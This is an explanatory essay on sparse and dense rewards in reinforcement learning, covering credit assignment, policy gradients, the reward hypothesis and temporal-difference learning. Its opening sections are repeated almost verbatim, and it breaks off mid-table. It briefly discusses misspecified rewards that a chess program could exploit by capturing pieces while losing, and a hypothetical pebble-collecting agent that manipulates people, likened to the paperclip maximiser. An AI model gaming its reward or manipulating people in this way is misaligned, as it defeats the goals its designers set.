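# Sparse and dense reward: whether rewarding only success is enough to train a capable system

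## What is a reward signal, and what makes it sparse or dense?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward, without showing it the right action. Chess programs, simulated walking robots and language models that solve mathematics problems learn at least partly this way.

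The designer of such a system can reward only success, e.g. with one point for a won game and nothing for anything before the end. This is a sparse reward. A dense reward also gives points along the way, for captured pieces, metres walked or correct steps in a proof. The choice affects which behaviour earns the most reward and how quickly (if ever) a learner finds that behaviour. People often confuse these two effects when they argue about rewards.

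### The vocabulary, on a lock with 20 digits

A lock has a fixed secret code of 20 binary digits. The learner sets the digits one at a time from left to right.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce any such task to three signals passed between a learner and everything outside it. The *state* is the information on which the learner bases its choice, here the digits set so far. The *action* is the choice, 0 or 1. The *reward* is the single number the learner gets back. An *attempt* (also called an "episode" or "rollout") is one complete try, here 20 actions. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. An untrained policy for the lock gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each at every digit.

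In the sparse version of the lock, the learner gets 1 point at the end if the whole code is right and 0 otherwise. In the dense version, it gets 1 point for each right digit and 0 for each wrong one, as it sets them. Of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible codes, the same one earns the most points in both versions, so the goal is the same and only the feedback along the way differs.

Theorists use similar locks as test cases. The one in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has ten actions at every step, and a single wrong choice leaves the learner in a dead end for the rest of the attempt. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) includes experiments on a sparse-reward lock and on a dense one, where the learner also collects reward as long as it stays on the right path.

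What the learner maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step from now counts as about 0.37. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, which suits tasks that end. One of the textbook's exercises describes a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. Its return is the same whether it escapes quickly or slowly, so it has no incentive to speed up. A discount factor below 1 would fix that, as would a reward of −1 for every step inside the maze.

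The *value function* is the average return from a given state if the learner keeps following its policy π:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

In chess with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and no discount, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. On the sparse lock, a learner that guesses at random and has the first 15 digits right is in a state worth 1/32, because it has a 1/2 chance of guessing each of the remaining five. With one wrong digit among the 15, the state is worth 0, even though the reward so far is zero in both cases. The environment provides rewards directly, but the learner has to estimate values from experience, as the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, points out.

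*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a good or bad result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. One common measure of an action's credit is its advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here q is the average return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. For the random guesser with 15 correct digits, a correct sixteenth digit raises the value from 1/32 to 1/16, so its advantage is +1/32, while a wrong digit has an advantage of −1/32. Pignatelli and colleagues list several competing measures and do not settle which should be called "credit".

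A *policy gradient* method turns rewards into changes of the policy. If θ stands for the learner's adjustable parameters, τ for an attempt, R(τ) for its total reward and J for the average of that total, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make the actions of that attempt more likely. The method multiplies this direction by the reward, so attempts that earned more affect the update more. In practice, people usually subtract the average reward first. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25, so the two successes get a weight of +0.75 and the six failures a weight of −0.25. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains that this subtraction reduces the noise in the estimate and leaves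 the average direction of the update unchanged.

### How a language model fits

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In Han and Hu's formulation, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action only adds that token to the text. The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. The model is the policy. This problem has the same structure as the sparse lock, with a far larger alphabet, although most questions have more than one acceptable answer and a trained model's first guesses are much better than random guesses.

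In mathematics and programming, an exact checker can supply the score. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Where no exact check exists, developers train another model to judge responses, for example by predicting which of two a person would prefer.

A single score for a long response makes credit assignment crude. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the policy gradient multiplies every term in that sum by the same number, so a helpful step and a useless digression in the same correct solution are reinforced equally. *RISE* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck because the gradient cannot separate helpful reasoning from irrelevant or harmful reasoning. Some developers therefore score smaller units, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026)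 arranges the options by "reward density", from one verifier score at the end of a response to feedback on segments and single steps.

### What "sparse" and "dense" run together

"Sparse" and "dense" usually describe how often reward arrives. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures this as the share of a task's possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. A reward is sparse if that share is above zero but far below one. The paper sets no threshold, so its definition ranks tasks by sparsity but doesn't divide them into sparse and dense.

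The phrase "more than the base reward" matters because a sparse reward can be non-zero at almost every step. In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a block to a target, the version labelled "sparse" gives −1 at every step until the block is within 5 centimetres of the target, and 0 while it stays there. The "dense" version gives minus the distance between block and target, which changes as the block moves.

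The frequency of rewards is also a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small task in which 3 of 101 transitions gave a reward, then disabled unrewarded transitions one at a time. This raised the density, but a program moving at random reached the goal less often. In a second experiment, they rewarded a team of agents for crossing laser beams on the way to an exit, and delayed the reward by zero to four steps. The density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

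"Sparse" is used both for rewards that are rare and for rewards that come late. Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confounds the two. Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate them in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. In "spatial" sparsity, few actions earn a high reward, while in "temporal" sparsity, the reward comes only after a sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other. In a game between two equal players, for example, the reward comes late, but each player wins about half the time, ignoring draws. With a lock that takes all 20 digits in one action, the reward for a correct guess would be immediate, but almost every guess would be wrong.

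In a mathematical model of chasing a target, rare rewards could slow learning exponentially, while adding time steps slowed it comparatively little. I am wary of assuming that extra steps have such a small effect in long tasks generally.

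## What is a reward signal, and what makes it sparse or dense?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward, without anyone showing it the right action. Chess programs, simulated walking robots and language models that solve mathematics problems all learn at least partly this way.

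A reward is sparse if the designer gives it only for success, e.g. one point for winning a game and nothing for anything before the end. It is dense if the designer also rewards progress along the way, e.g. captured pieces, metres walked or correct steps in a proof. This choice affects both which behaviour earns the most reward and how quickly, if ever, a learner finds it. People often confuse these two effects when arguing about rewards.

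### The vocabulary, on a lock with 20 digits

For example, a learner might try to open a lock with a fixed, secret code of 20 binary digits, setting the digits one at a time from left to right.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), reduces any task of this sort to three signals that pass between a learner and everything outside it. The *state* is the information the learner uses to choose, here the digits set so far. The *action* is the choice, here 0 or 1. The *reward* is the single number the learner receives in return. An *attempt*, also called an "episode" or "rollout", is one complete try, here 20 actions. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing, usually a set of probabilities. An untrained policy for the lock gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each at every digit.

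The sparse version of the lock gives a reward of 1 at the end if the whole code is right and 0 otherwise. The dense version gives a reward as the learner sets each digit, 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible codes, the same one earns the most reward in both versions, so the goal is the same and only the feedback along the way differs.

Theorists use similar locks as test cases. The lock in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has ten actions at every step, and a single wrong action leaves the learner in a dead end for the rest of the attempt. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022) includes experiments on a sparse-reward lock and a dense-reward one, where the learner also collects reward for as long as it stays on the right path.

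What the learner maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the hundredth step from now counts as about 0.37. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, which suits tasks that end. One of the textbook's exercises describes a maze robot that gets a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. A slow escape gives the same return as a quick one, so the reward doesn't favour speed. Setting γ below 1 would change that, and so would a reward of −1 for every step inside the maze.

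The *value function* is the average return from a given state if the learner keeps following its policy π:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

In chess with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and no discount, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. On the sparse lock, a learner that guesses at random and has the first 15 digits right is in a state worth 1/32, because it still has to guess five binary digits correctly. If one of the first 15 digits is wrong, the state is worth 0. The reward so far is zero in both cases. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, points out that the environment gives rewards directly, but the learner has to estimate values from experience.

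*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a good or bad result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. One common measure of an action's credit is its advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Here q is the average return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. For the random guesser with 15 correct digits, a correct sixteenth digit raises the value from 1/32 to 1/16, so its advantage is +1/32, while a wrong digit has an advantage of −1/32. Pignatelli and colleagues list several rival measures and leave open which should be called "credit".

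A *policy gradient* method turns rewards into changes of the policy. If θ stands for the learner's adjustable parameters, τ for an attempt, R(τ) for its total reward and J for the average of that total, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt's actions more likely. The method multiplies this direction by the reward, so attempts that earned more have more influence on the update. In practice, people usually subtract the average reward first. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each. The average is 0.25, so the two successes get a weight of +0.75 and the six failures a weight of −0.25. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that a baseline of this kind reduces the noise in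 the estimate and leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

### How a language model fits

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In Han and Hu's formulation, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token, which only adds that token to the text. Every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score for the whole response. This has the same structure as the sparse lock, with a far larger alphabet, although many questions have more than one acceptable answer and a trained model's first guesses are much better than coin flips.

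In mathematics and programming, an exact checker can supply the score. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the standard reward as 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Where no exact check exists, developers train another model to judge responses, for example by predicting which of two a person would prefer.

A single score for a long response makes credit assignment crude. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the policy gradient multiplies each term's gradient by the same number. An insightful step and a useless digression in the same correct solution are therefore reinforced equally, which *RISE* (2026) describes as a bottleneck. Some developers score smaller units to address this. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) arranges the options by "reward density", from one verifier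 score at the end of a response to feedback on segments and single steps.

### What "sparse" and "dense" run together

"Sparse" and "dense" most often describe how frequently reward arrives. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) measures this as the share of all possible transitions in a task (a state, an action and the state that follows) that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. A reward is sparse if that share is above zero and far below one. The paper sets no threshold, so its definition can rank tasks by sparsity but can't divide them into sparse and dense.

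A sparse reward need not be zero before the agent succeeds. In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a block to a target, the "sparse" version gives a reward of −1 at every step until the block is within 5 centimetres of the target, and 0 while it stays there. The arm therefore receives the same reward wherever the block is outside that range. In the "dense" version, the reward is minus the distance between block and target, so it changes as the block moves closer or farther away.

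How often a task gives rewards is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small task in which 3 of 101 transitions gave a reward, then disabled unrewarded transitions one at a time. As the reward density rose, a program moving at random reached the goal less often. In a second experiment, they rewarded a team of agents for crossing laser beams on the way to an exit, and delayed the reward by zero to four steps. The density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the shorter the delay was.

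"Sparse" is used both for rewards that are rare and for rewards that are late. Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confounds the two. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish "spatial" sparsity, where few actions earn a high reward, from "temporal" sparsity, where the reward comes only after a sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other. In a game between two equal players, the reward comes late, but each player wins about half the time, ignoring draws. If a lock took all 20 digits in one action, the reward for a correct guess would be immediate, but almost every guess would be wrong.

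In Vastola and Rajan's mathematical model of chasing a target, rare rewards could slow learning exponentially, while late ones slowed it comparatively little. This offers only limited reassurance about long tasks, because the main reward in their model depends only on where the learner ends up, so extra steps do not make the target harder to hit. On the lock, each extra digit delays the reward and also makes it rarer, because it doubles the number of codes.

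The number of components in a reward is separate from how sparse or dense it is. Most algorithms take one number, but that number can be a sum. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each step, it receives 5 points for staying upright plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus penalties for large joint torques and hard contact forces. By default, a robot that only stands for a full attempt of 1,000 steps collects about 5,000 points, and walking at one metre per second would add only 1,250. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* keeps forward speed and the torque penalty as two separate numbers, and its documentation gives the weights that combine them into the original reward. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language-model developers typically combine aims such as helpfulness,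 harmlessness and conciseness in a fixed weighted sum.

The number of components in a reward and how often it is given vary independently, and *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) treats them as separate dimensions. If a response gets one score for correctness and one for brevity, both at the end, its reward has two components but is still sparse.

Reward is easily confused with training signal in general. A training signal is anything that changes the learner's parameters, and reward is only one source of it. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and training raises the probability of the token that follows. The model is corrected at every position, so the signal is about as dense as it could be. But this signal is not a reward, because the model takes no actions, its predictions don't affect what comes next in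 the text, and there is no return to maximise. *Introduction* makes the same distinction between learning from labelled examples, where each label gives the correct action, and learning from reward, where the learner has to discover good actions by trying them.

A sparse reward can also produce a dense training signal. A chess program rewarded only for the result of a game can learn to predict that result from every position. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about training on human feedback, where a method can carry the single reward at the end of a response back to each token.

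Some feedback is neither reward nor training signal. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a three-digit lock in which the model is told, after each guess, whether each digit is in the right place, in the wrong place or absent from the code. This feedback is part of what the model observes, so it helps the model choose the next guess but doesn't add to its score. Only the full code earns a point, so the lock has a sparse reward by the definitions above.

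Four familiar cases come out as follows.

| Case | When reward arrives | Components | Is the signal a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess scored by result | Once, at the end of the game | One | Yes |
| Chess with points for captures | At each capture and at the end | Two, in one sum | Yes |
| Robot paid for forward motion | At every step | One in the simplest form, four in *Humanoid* | Yes |
| Pretraining | Never | None | No, although a correction comes at every token |

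Chess with points for captures and the walking robot both have denser rewards than chess scored only by result, but for different reasons. Captures are a means to winning, so the designer adds points for them, making the reward a *shaped* one. The robot's goal is forward motion itself, which it achieves a little at a time, so rewarding the goal directly gives a dense reward.

### The puzzle

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for actually winning, but many working systems train on much more than that. The robot-training toolkit from mujocolab offers reward terms for posture, joint limits, electrical power and keeping the body level, which a designer can add together at every step. For language models, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that existing systems often combine scores for single steps with a score for the outcome.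 A language model has also usually been pretrained, with a correction at every token, before it receives its first reward.

The textbook's advice and the engineers' habits may be compatible, because the advice can concern which reward specifies the goal correctly, while the habits concern which signals let a learner reach that goal with the data it has. On the 20-digit lock, the sparse reward specifies the goal perfectly, but a learner that starts by guessing will receive zero reward on almost every attempt.

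## Why is rewarding only a win said to be enough?

The advice to reward only wins comes from a short passage in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Sutton and Barto write that a chess program should earn reward for winning, but not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If subgoals earned reward, the program might achieve them without achieving the real goal, e.g. by taking pieces but losing the game. The designer should use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to get it.

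According to a footnote, knowledge about how to win is better put in the initial policy, so that the program starts with sensible moves, or in the initial value function, so that it starts with rough estimates of which positions are good. A program that starts out valuing a queen at nine pawns can revise that estimate after losing enough games, whereas a reward for taking queens stays the same however many games it loses. Another footnote refers to a later section on designing effective reward signals, so this passage isn't all of the book's advice.

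Sutton and Barto object to rewarding the means to a goal, not to giving frequent rewards. They suggest giving a can-collecting robot +1 per can and perhaps a penalty when somebody yells at it. In chess, the goal is to win, which happens only at the end of the game, so following their advice gives a sparse reward.

Four separate arguments support the advice, and they lead to different conclusions.

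### Specification: a substitute goal can reward the wrong behaviour

Sutton and Barto's argument is about whether the reward specifies the intended goal. Suppose a designer gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 for each captured piece. A careful program that wins every game with an average of 3 captures earns 1.3 per game. A greedy program wins 60% of its games, loses the other 40% and averages 12 captures. It earns 0.2 per game from results and 1.2 from captures, or 1.4 in total. Training on this reward would favour the greedy program.

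With 0.01 per capture, the careful program would earn 1.03 and the greedy one 0.32, so the better player would again score higher. Intermediate rewards can therefore change which behaviour is best, but they don't always. On the 20-digit lock, a point for each correct digit left the best code unchanged. In chess, nobody can check every possible strategy to confirm that a bonus for captures is harmless, so rewarding only wins is the safer default.

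The argument also assumes that the designer can write down the true goal. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but in most other tasks "success" is also a substitute for the goal. The maze robot's only reward was +1 for escaping, with no discount, so the reward left out the designer's wish for speed. In mathematics, an answer checker gives full marks to a right answer even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put a "meaningful dollar figure" on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A household robot rewarded only for finished chores would lose no reward for doing either.

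### The human ceiling: rewarded subgoals contain beliefs about good play

Now suppose the designer penalises the program 0.9 points for losing its queen, because players conventionally value a queen at nine pawns. A queen sacrifice that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 90% (ignoring draws) raises the average result from 0 to 0.8. The program would refuse the sacrifice, because the penalty is larger than the gain. The penalty has made a rule of thumb about how to win part of the goal. If the program were rewarded only for the result, it would give up the queen.

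The penalty in this example discourages good sacrifices without ruling them all out. Silver and Sutton (2025) describe a stricter limit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. If a person judges actions before seeing their consequences, the learner can't discover strategies that the judge underrates, and this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. Silver and Sutton recommend "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. People can still supply these, for example by reporting whether a cake they ate was tasty. Silver and Sutton consider that better feedback than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

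This is a good argument against using human guesses as rewards, but it doesn't favour sparse rewards over dense ones. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, which a wearable device can report every day.

It also doesn't count against using human knowledge outside the reward. AlphaProof, one of their main examples, proves theorems in a formal language. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. This fits the textbook's footnote, since the human knowledge went into the starting point and the feedback came from a formal proving system.

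A ceiling also matters only to a learner that can get close to it. A penalty for losing the queen would do little harm to a beginner that loses it by accident in every game.

### Emergence: one goal demands many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that perception, language, planning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. To minimise hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead rivals. In a rich enough environment, an agent can't maximise reward without such abilities, so the designer needn't reward each one separately.

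"Reward is Enough" argues that many different rewards should each be enough to produce intelligence. Its most extreme example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or set up a corporation.

The hypothesis in "Reward is enough" is about behaviour that maximises reward, however the agent acquired it. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a complex environment will in practice develop such behaviour. Their main evidence is game programs such as AlphaZero, whose reward in Go was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learned to play new opening sequences and to balance influence and territory, although neither was rewarded directly.

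TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. One version of the claim is true but useless. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains, a designer who already knows the desired policy can make it optimal by giving a reward of +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for each that doesn't. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can encode any behaviour this way, but say they are making a stronger claim, that abilities arise from rewards chosen for other purposes.

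Go is evidence for the stronger claim, but only for abilities that the game requires. A board game doesn't require language, so AlphaZero didn't learn any. McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough" and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title.

Despite its title, the paper gives little support to sparse rewards. If many different rewards produce the same abilities, there is no reason to think a bonus for captures would prevent them. In the pebble example, the agent is rewarded for every pebble it collects. For long or endless streams of experience, Silver and colleagues write that "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". They don't guarantee how much experience a learner needs, and they accept that it is possible to construct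 environments where learning fails.

They also ask whether the reward signal is "too impoverished" to learn from efficiently. They answer that an agent can use other signals from its experience, such as its own value estimates, predictions of what it will observe next, and the behaviour of other agents. Their claim is therefore that reward is enough as an objective, though the learner may need much more than the reward to achieve it.

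### Scale: more computation cures noise but not bias

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which make use of growing computing power eventually work best. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He writes that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that the gains later level off and the approach even inhibits progress.

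The essay doesn't mention reward, so using it to argue for rewarding only wins requires the added premise that more computation removes noise but not bias.

The result of a single game is a noisy measure of skill. To tell a program that wins 51% of its games from one that wins 50%, a tester needs about 20,000 games from each before the difference is twice its standard error. This is a minor obstacle for a computer that can play millions of games, and the error keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games. But more games don't reduce a bias, such as the one created by rewarding captures. With 0.1 points per capture, the greedy program averages 1.4 points and the careful one 1.3, so more games only make it more certain that training will prefer the program that wins less often.

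I find this convincing for learners that win at least sometimes. If a learner never wins, its results have no differences to average. On a lock with 60 binary digits, random guessing would take about 10¹⁸ attempts on average, or more than 36 years at a billion attempts per second. More computation would solve this in principle, but the wait would be impractical.

Sutton also gives part of the credit for the breakthrough in Go to learning a value function through self-play, which gave the programs dense guidance. His warning is about knowledge that people build in by hand, and he grants that even this helps in the short term. Anyone with a fixed computing budget may never reach the point where it starts to hurt.

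### Can one number express every goal?

All four arguments depend on a designer being able to express the goal as a reward. Just before the chess passage, Sutton and Barto state the *reward hypothesis*, under which this is always possible because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number.

Abel and colleagues found counterexamples for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. Imagine two rooms, each with a red and a green button, where either button takes the learner to the other room. The designer wants it to press red in one room and green in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write x for the rewards in the first room and y for those in the second. Over one visit to each room, the two acceptable policies earn

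$$x_{red} + y_{green} \quad\text{and}\quad x_{green} + y_{red},$$

while the unacceptable ones earn

$$x_{red} + y_{red} \quad\text{and}\quad x_{green} + y_{green}.$$

Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. For the same reason, no Markov reward on a grid can express "always move in the same direction, whichever it is" if the state contains only the learner's position. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all their settings, some sets had no matching reward.

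Adding memory to the state solves the button problem. If the state records which button the learner pressed last, the designer can reward pressing the other one. A language model's state already includes all the text it has written, so a checker can reward a pattern across the whole response. The objection is therefore much less serious for language models than for a robot that observes only its position.

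Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the general conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. They prove that a Markov reward matching these preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
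2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing both options with the same chance of a third option doesn't change which is preferred.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

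If all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the familiar return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Chess easily meets these conditions. For example, continuity requires that at some chance of winning, a player would be equally willing to risk a loss for a win or accept a draw. With rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, that chance is 50%. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would value the results differently, but one number for each result would still be enough.

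Goals with hard limits can violate independence. Suppose a taxi should make as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A gives 8 trips for 10 units and plan B gives 12 trips for 12 units. B exceeds the limit, so the designer must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these plans and plan C, which gives 4 trips for 8 units. A and C together average 6 trips for 9 units, while B and C average 8 trips for 10 units. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with B, even though the same plan was added to both options. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can also violate continuity.

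Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable. A designer who writes down a reward has to compare them anyway. The paper recommends that researchers keep using rewards but stay open to other ways of describing goals.

In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) reply to Silver and colleagues' claim that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums rule out some compromises and fix the trade-off in advance. They would keep the objectives as separate numbers so that the agent can learn about goals it may have later. They acknowledge that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives by itself, but think it more practical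 to build these in explicitly.

In their safety objection, they accept the claim about emergence for the sake of argument. They compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit, with disastrous results. If collecting pebbles really led an agent to manipulate people and build corporations, the reward would be enough for intelligence, but nobody should want to build the agent.

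These objections limit which goals a single reward can represent, but none of them is a reason to reward captures in chess. They mostly concern how many components a reward has, not how often the system receives it.

### What Silver and Sutton have argued since

In 2025, Silver and Sutton still mentioned the argument that a single simple reward, optimised very effectively, may be enough to produce broad intelligence. But they accepted that pursuing one fixed signal doesn't seem to give users an AI they can reliably steer towards their own goals.

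Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output one number. It might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to correct the reward function. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from grounded signals.

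This keeps the single number from the reward hypothesis but gives up the idea that a designer should choose one simple signal and keep it fixed. It also brings human judgement back into the reward, although users would judge results they had experienced. Sutton argued for learning from experience again in a talk that the Canadian research institute Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

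### A correct reward and a learnable one

Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two roles of reward. Reward defines the task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. Their theorems cover only the first role. So does Bowling and colleagues' result, which shows when a reward with the right optimum exists, but not whether a learner could find that optimum in a reasonable time.

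One of Abel and colleagues' experiments involves both roles. A learner had to cross a small grid to a flag without entering a fire, and on 35% of its moves it slipped sideways. The usual reward was +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. The researchers wanted the learner to follow either of two very cautious policies, so they computed a different reward directly from those policies. With the computed reward, the learner quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and, on average, never completely matched either. The computed reward was better in both roles, but the researchers could compute it only because they already knew which policies they wanted, which they wouldn't know for a problem that nobody has solved.

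The arguments for win-only rewards don't show that a system becomes more capable if it has fewer signals to learn from, though people sometimes use them to claim this. A program with a perfectly specified reward may still never win a game, so the specification argument doesn't support the claim. The emergence argument doesn't either, because Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce the same abilities and want agents to use additional signals. The argument about human ceilings supports only removing mistaken human judgements from the reward.

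The argument from scale comes closest to showing that rewarding only a win is enough, because it concerns how capable systems become in the long run. But it applies only to guidance that people design by hand, and it requires plenty of computation and a learner that sometimes succeeds. Under those conditions, Sutton's essay is a reason to remove a hand-written bonus for captures from a chess program, but not the value function the program learned from its own games.

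## How do game programs learn from nothing but the result?

A chess program rewarded only for winning has to evaluate dozens of moves from a single result. A value function helps by predicting the result from each position, so the program can evaluate a move before the game ends. The best-known game programs also rely heavily on search to evaluate moves.

### How a reward at the end reaches the first move

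Take a game with five positions in a row, A to E. Each position leads to the next, and the move from E wins the game and earns a reward of 1. All other moves earn 0. The learner keeps a value for each position, starting at zero, and after every move it applies the temporal-difference rule:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s is the position before the move, s′ the position after it and r the reward for the move. The step size α sets how far the old value shifts towards the new estimate. In this example α is 0.5, there is no discount, and the value after the end of the game is zero.

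In the first game, nothing changes until the last move. That move earns a reward of 1 where the learner had predicted 0, so the value of E rises halfway, to 0.5. In the second game, the move from D leads to a position now worth 0.5. D therefore rises to 0.25, although the move itself earned nothing, and E rises to 0.75. The first five games go like this:

| After game | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
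| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
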